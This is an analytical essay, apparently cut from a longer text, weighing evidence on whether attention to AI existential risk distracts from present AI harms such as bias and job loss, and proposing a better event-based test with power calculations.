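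If 10% of readers normally opened a story about B, an experiment with 15,200 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 8.6%. Detecting a fall to 9.5% would require roughly 110,000 people, which is feasible for a website that reaches almost half of Germany's adult internet users in a month. Such an experiment could show whether reading about A makes the same person read less about B. Only an experiment on a whole community could include the effects of readers posting about A and editors responding.

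## Does attention to existential risk from AI reduce attention to its present harms?

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The present harms are those that critics say AI already causes, such as bias, job loss, misinformation and surveillance. Since 2023, people on both sides of the dispute over AI have made confident claims about whether attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, but few have tested them.

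### The warnings of 2023 and the replies

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. On 29 March Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Time* that AI development should stop altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in early May to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

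Critics objected to the open letter at once. DAIR (2023), a research institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, replied on 31 March that the harms of AI "are real and present". In June an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial. *AI and the falling sky* makes a similar argument in an academic journal, but also recommends taking existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

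The critics meant different things by distraction. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, was worried about money and legislators' attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* attributed distraction to people having finite attention and taking cues from one another about where to direct it. But it mainly warned that concern about human extinction from AI would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, rather than from AI's present harms.

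Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument and reject it. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter. Their examples show that politicians kept dealing with present harms, but not whether they would have done more without warnings about existential risk.

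Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a recent version of this claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that AI companies talk about extinction to divert policymakers. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later. The timing fits his account, but the companies' ordinary lobbying for weaker rules could have produced the same result. Search data can only test whether the public looked up present harms less, not what influenced the Commission.

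### What searches showed in 2023

Erich Grunewald published such a test in December 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it. Grunewald works in AI governance and disclosed that he is closer to the camp concerned with existential risk. He used Google search data from 1 January 2022 onwards for fourteen outcomes: four topics, five critics of AI and five organisations.

In his causal model, general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and the outcome, and interest in existential risk may also affect interest in the outcome. Anything else that affects one of these three interests must be unrelated to whatever else affects the other two. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a series normally varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a typical week to about the 62nd percentile.

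| Outcome | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
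| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
| Deborah Raji | −0.1 | −0.38 to 0.10 | +0.3 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | −0.1 | −0.36 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 0.0 | −0.26 to 0.17 | −0.2 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Partnership on AI | −0.1 | −0.30 to 0.03 | +1.0 |

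The last column compares the months after the surge in attention to existential risk with the months between ChatGPT's launch and that surge. Interest in eleven of the fourteen outcomes rose. This is evidence that attention to present harms didn't collapse, but interest in AI as a whole was growing too, so the warnings may still have drawn some attention away from those harms.

Four of the intervals exclude zero, two in each direction. They shouldn't be treated as cancelling out, because the two negative results are for topics, while the two positive ones are for a critic and a campaign group. Bender, a linguist, co-wrote DAIR's reply to the open letter, so people may have looked her up because of what she said about existential risk. That would be attention to the dispute, and it may have involved no reading about biased software. The negative results are also hard to interpret, because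 most searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI, as Grunewald points out, and students look up "AI ethics" for coursework.

Controlling for general interest in AI can also leave errors in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. General interest measures AI news only roughly, so some false spillover can remain. But the warnings themselves presumably made people look up AI, so controlling for that interest can create false crowding out.

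Grunewald checked the model on people who warn about existential risk, since interest in the risk should raise interest in them. The estimates were 0.3 for Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark, 0.1 for Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano. He takes this as mild support for the model. It could equally be a reason to doubt the model, because the estimated effect was larger for Bender than for any of them, and it was almost zero for Yudkowsky even though his own article was part of the news in that period. If the method can hardly detect that link, an estimate near zero for a present harm is weak evidence that there is no effect.

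The intervals may also be too narrow, since Grunewald doesn't mention correcting them for autocorrelation. If they should be twice as wide, only Bender's would still exclude zero, and just barely.

He also looked at Twitter followers and foundation grants. Critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast during the surge as before it, and Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan saw sudden jumps. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for DAIR rose by about two thirds. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and ChatGPT had made every kind of work on AI easier to fund.

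Evidence from government policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk, which Grunewald counts as some evidence that it was drawing attention away from present harms. He considers each piece of his evidence weak, and concludes only that together they give some reason to think attention to existential risk had not yet reduced attention to present harms.

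### What the survey experiments tested

Experiments avoid the problem of common news by randomly assigning what people see. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

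Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. This table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests:

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
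| Capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and most of the estimates for immediate harms are also positive. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (adjusted $p$ = 0.051) and was not reproduced in Experiment 3. The interval around the Experiment 3 estimate, inferred from the published $p$-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

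But they measured concern, not attention. During the pandemic, concern about climate change hardly moved while attention to it fell sharply.

The experiments also added headlines without taking any away. The group that read about existential risk saw five headlines about it, and the control group saw no headlines. But a newspaper with limited space may cut stories on one topic to make room for another. Suppose it has room for ten stories about AI a month and usually prints eight on present harms and two on existential risk. If it prints five of each after a famous scientist warns of extinction, its readers see three more stories on existential risk and three fewer on present harms.

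Comparing the group that saw existential-risk headlines with the group that saw immediate-risk headlines would be a closer test, because it would show how concern changes when one kind of story replaces the other. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can make this comparison. But it would show the effect of a few minutes' reading, not of months of different coverage. It would also leave out editors' choices about what to cover, because the experiment fixed the headlines in advance.

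Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that talk of long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. After Hoes's paper appeared, Narayanan, one of the critics whose followers Grunewald counted, wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and that he didn't think distraction had happened among the groups that lobby on AI either.

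### Newer evidence on news, searches and opinion

Studies of news content give an upper limit on how much coverage of AI's other harms existential risk could have displaced. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify 16,312 articles from 27 countries on the negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, societal risks such as job loss and deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9%. If each of the roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk replaced one on another harm, they reduced coverage of other harms by about 7%.

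That is a small loss over the whole period, but the average could hide a much larger one in the spring of 2023. It also counts a front-page story and a short item equally. The classification is rough, since the model's category for an article often differed from the one human annotators chose.

Categories in published studies can also mix the two issues. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, used a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covered 20% of the American articles. In this category, right-wing outlets tended to warn of extinction, while left-wing outlets tended to complain that ChatGPT's safeguards were easy to break. A rise in the category could therefore come from more coverage of either existential risk or present harms.

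In searches, the clearest recent pattern is that attention to existential risk rose along with attention to a present harm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, hardly responded to the British AI summit that November, and rose again in August 2025. The paper links this last rise to a much larger one in "AI suicide", which followed news about Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI after he died by suicide.

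If they are right, attention to a present harm increased attention to existential risk. But they date the rise in "AI extinction" to the middle of August and the press stories about suicide to late August, so the supposed effect came before its cause. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 on 7 August, which could have made people look up many AI topics. The same chart shows a peak in "AI suicide" in April 2023, after a man's death in Belgium. Anyone who compares attention to present harms before and after the open letter therefore has to account for a story about a present harm that broke at about the same time.

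Trippenbach and colleagues also asked 1,063 Americans which of several messages would make them most and least likely to take action. Messages about jobs ranked highest and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. Because people had to choose between messages, the result shows how the themes rank against each other, but not whether hearing one makes the others less persuasive.

Polls suggest that concern about both issues is widespread. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, with little change over time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed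 that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These figures count against the idea that one worry has replaced the other, but they don't show how concerned people would have been about jobs without the warnings about extinction.

Polls can't yet confirm that the search data measure public attention, either. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American searches for 20 AI terms into one index and reports a correlation of 0.57 with the share of people who told pollsters they had heard a lot about AI. The comparison has only three data points, and three pairs of random numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 61% of the time. Because the index combines all the AI terms, it also can't separate attention to existential risk from attention to present harms.

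*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts that named any of five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. Posts about most of the families jumped at a release or a scandal and soon fell back. The researchers counted product names, so their data can't show one issue crowding out another. The data can show which weeks a study of attention to existential risk and present harms should avoid.

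### How to design a better test

A better test would start with a list of events, published before anyone looks at attention to present harms. Each event should be only about extinction or loss of control and have a date set well in advance, such as a book's publication or a scheduled report. An event should drop off the list if a major AI company released a model within two weeks of it, or if Google's data were faulty at the time. Events should also be far enough apart that the weeks after one don't overlap with the weeks after the next.

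Researchers need to check dates against a source from the time. Grunewald dates the open letter to 22 March 2023, while DAIR gives its publication date as Tuesday 28 March. In daily data, using the earlier date would count the six days before publication as part of the public's reaction.

The researcher should then check whether attention to existential risk rose, by counting searches and posts about extinction or loss of control. It is better to keep every event on the list, even those nobody noticed, than only those followed by a surge. Surges are more likely when other AI news is drawing people in, so selecting for them would reintroduce that news as a common cause of attention to both issues.

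Attention to present harms should be measured using specific harms, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition, deepfakes, AI-related layoffs and biased hiring software. Critics' names are a poor measure because journalists also quote critics about existential risk. For each harm, the researcher could collect searches, views of the matching Wikipedia article and the number of distinct people posting about it. Choosing a single average of the logarithms of these series in advance would prevent anyone from picking out the one harm for which attention happened to fall.

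A study should treat coverage of present harms as a separate outcome rather than a control. If coverage and searches both fall, newsrooms may be responsible, but if only searches fall, the cause is more likely to be readers' limited attention. Suitable controls include the season, the timing of model releases and the amount of AI news in the week before the event. The regression should not control for general interest in AI after the event, for the same reason that Grunewald's estimates are hard to interpret.

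The negative controls should be subjects that the same reporters cover but that a warning about AI could hardly affect, such as data breaches or disputes over app stores. The researcher should also repeat the analysis for randomly chosen weeks without an event.

Both sides could agree beforehand on what would count against them. Suppose they decide that a fall of less than 10% would be too small to matter:

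| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Attention to present harms falls by more than 10%, the interval excludes zero, and the negative controls don't fall | The denial that existential risk distracts people |
| The interval excludes any fall of 10% or more, and the negative controls are stable | The claim that existential risk distracts people |
| The negative controls fall by a similar amount | Neither, because other news could explain both falls |
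| The interval includes both zero and a fall of 10% | Neither, because the data are too noisy |

Researchers could also run the test in reverse, measuring whether events about present harms change attention to existential risk. If each issue gained attention when the other was in the news, a shared interest in AI would be a more plausible explanation than competition for a fixed supply of attention.

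### How large a fall the test could detect

Suppose that attention to present harms varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 25%. The researcher compares the average for the 4 weeks after an event with the average for the 52 weeks before it. If the weekly errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.25\sqrt{\frac{1}{52}+\frac{1}{4}} \approx 0.13.$$

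For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.36 on the log scale, which is a fall of about 30%. Data from one event can therefore reliably detect only a large loss of attention.

Averaging over ten separate events divides the standard error by $\sqrt{10}$, so the test could detect a fall of about 11%. If the estimate were zero, its confidence interval would run from about −8% to +8%. The test could exclude a fall of 10% only if the estimate were about −2% or higher.

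With real data, the smallest detectable fall would be larger. If 60% of each week's error carries over to the next, it rises to about 43% for one event and 16% for ten. Events in the same year also share most of their baseline. If all ten events used the same 52 weeks, the smallest detectable fall would rise from 11% to 14%, even with independent errors. Following a single event for 12 weeks instead of 4 would reduce the smallest detectable fall to about 20%, but only if the effect lasted that long and no other AI story intervened.

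These limits matter because searches for existential risk are rare. Suppose people search for present harms 100 times as often as for AI extinction, and an event triples searches about extinction. The extra searches would equal 2% of those for present harms. Even if every one of them replaced a search about a present harm, detecting the loss would take more than 300 events. People swapping one search for another could not cause a fall of 11% or more, so a fall that large would need another cause, such as editors dropping stories. Testing whether reading about extinction makes the same person read less about bias would require an experiment on readers.

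### Candidate events from 2025 and 2026

Several well-known warnings from 2025 look like natural choices, but each has a problem:

| Event | What else happened | Problem with the search data |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 29 January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January | None known |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that can end in human extinction, 3 April 2025 | President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the day before | None known |
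| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 16 September 2025 | Parents testified to a US Senate subcommittee about chatbots and teenage suicide the same day | The following four weeks run up to the surge of mid-October |
| Open statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | OpenAI had released a web browser the day before | It came just after the surge of mid-October |

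The first option, the report, can't be used because it was published around the time of DeepSeek's release, which produced the largest peak in the posts that Huynh and colleagues collected. The report would have been a poor measure of attention to existential risk even in a quiet month, because it also covers present harms such as bias and deepfakes.

*AI 2027* is the best of the four, because tariffs have little to do with AI and should have reduced attention to both existential risk and present harms. The negative controls could show by how much. But the tariffs may also have kept many people from hearing about the scenario, and without a clear rise in attention to existential risk, we can't test whether such a rise reduces attention to present harms.

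The Senate hearing makes the book's release a poor test of whether attention to existential risk changes attention to chatbot-related suicide, the most obvious present harm to study. Attention to chatbots and suicide was probably already high because of the Raine lawsuit in late August. If it rose again after 16 September, the rise could look like spillover from the book when the hearing may have caused it. The book could also seem to have crowded out the issue if attention was simply continuing to fade from its August peak. Attention to algorithmic bias or facial recognition would be a safer outcome to measure.

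A researcher should also leave the terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" out of any search series that includes 5 June to 1 August 2025, when both showed an unexplained rise. This affects the baseline for the book and the October statement. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, so what worldwide search data measure may have gradually changed during the baseline year. This would affect data from the United States less, because it already had AI answers in 2024.

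The 2026 events that Huynh and colleagues mark are more useful for choosing which weeks to exclude, or for testing the reverse effect, whether attention to present harms changes attention to existential risk. The scandal over sexual images of children made with the chatbot Grok concerned a present harm, so it could be used for the reverse test. The backlash over the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model, is harder to classify, since military AI raises fears about both surveillance and loss of control. The release of Claude Fable 5 is a reason to exclude other events around that date. The executive order of 29 September 2026 can't be used as an event about existential risk either, because it changed the meaning of "super intelligence" in official documents.

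That leaves one usable event in two years. At that rate, collecting ten would take about twenty years. News outlets could speed this up by agreeing to publish stories about existential risk in weeks chosen by a coin flip, as American outlets did for other subjects between 2014 and 2016.
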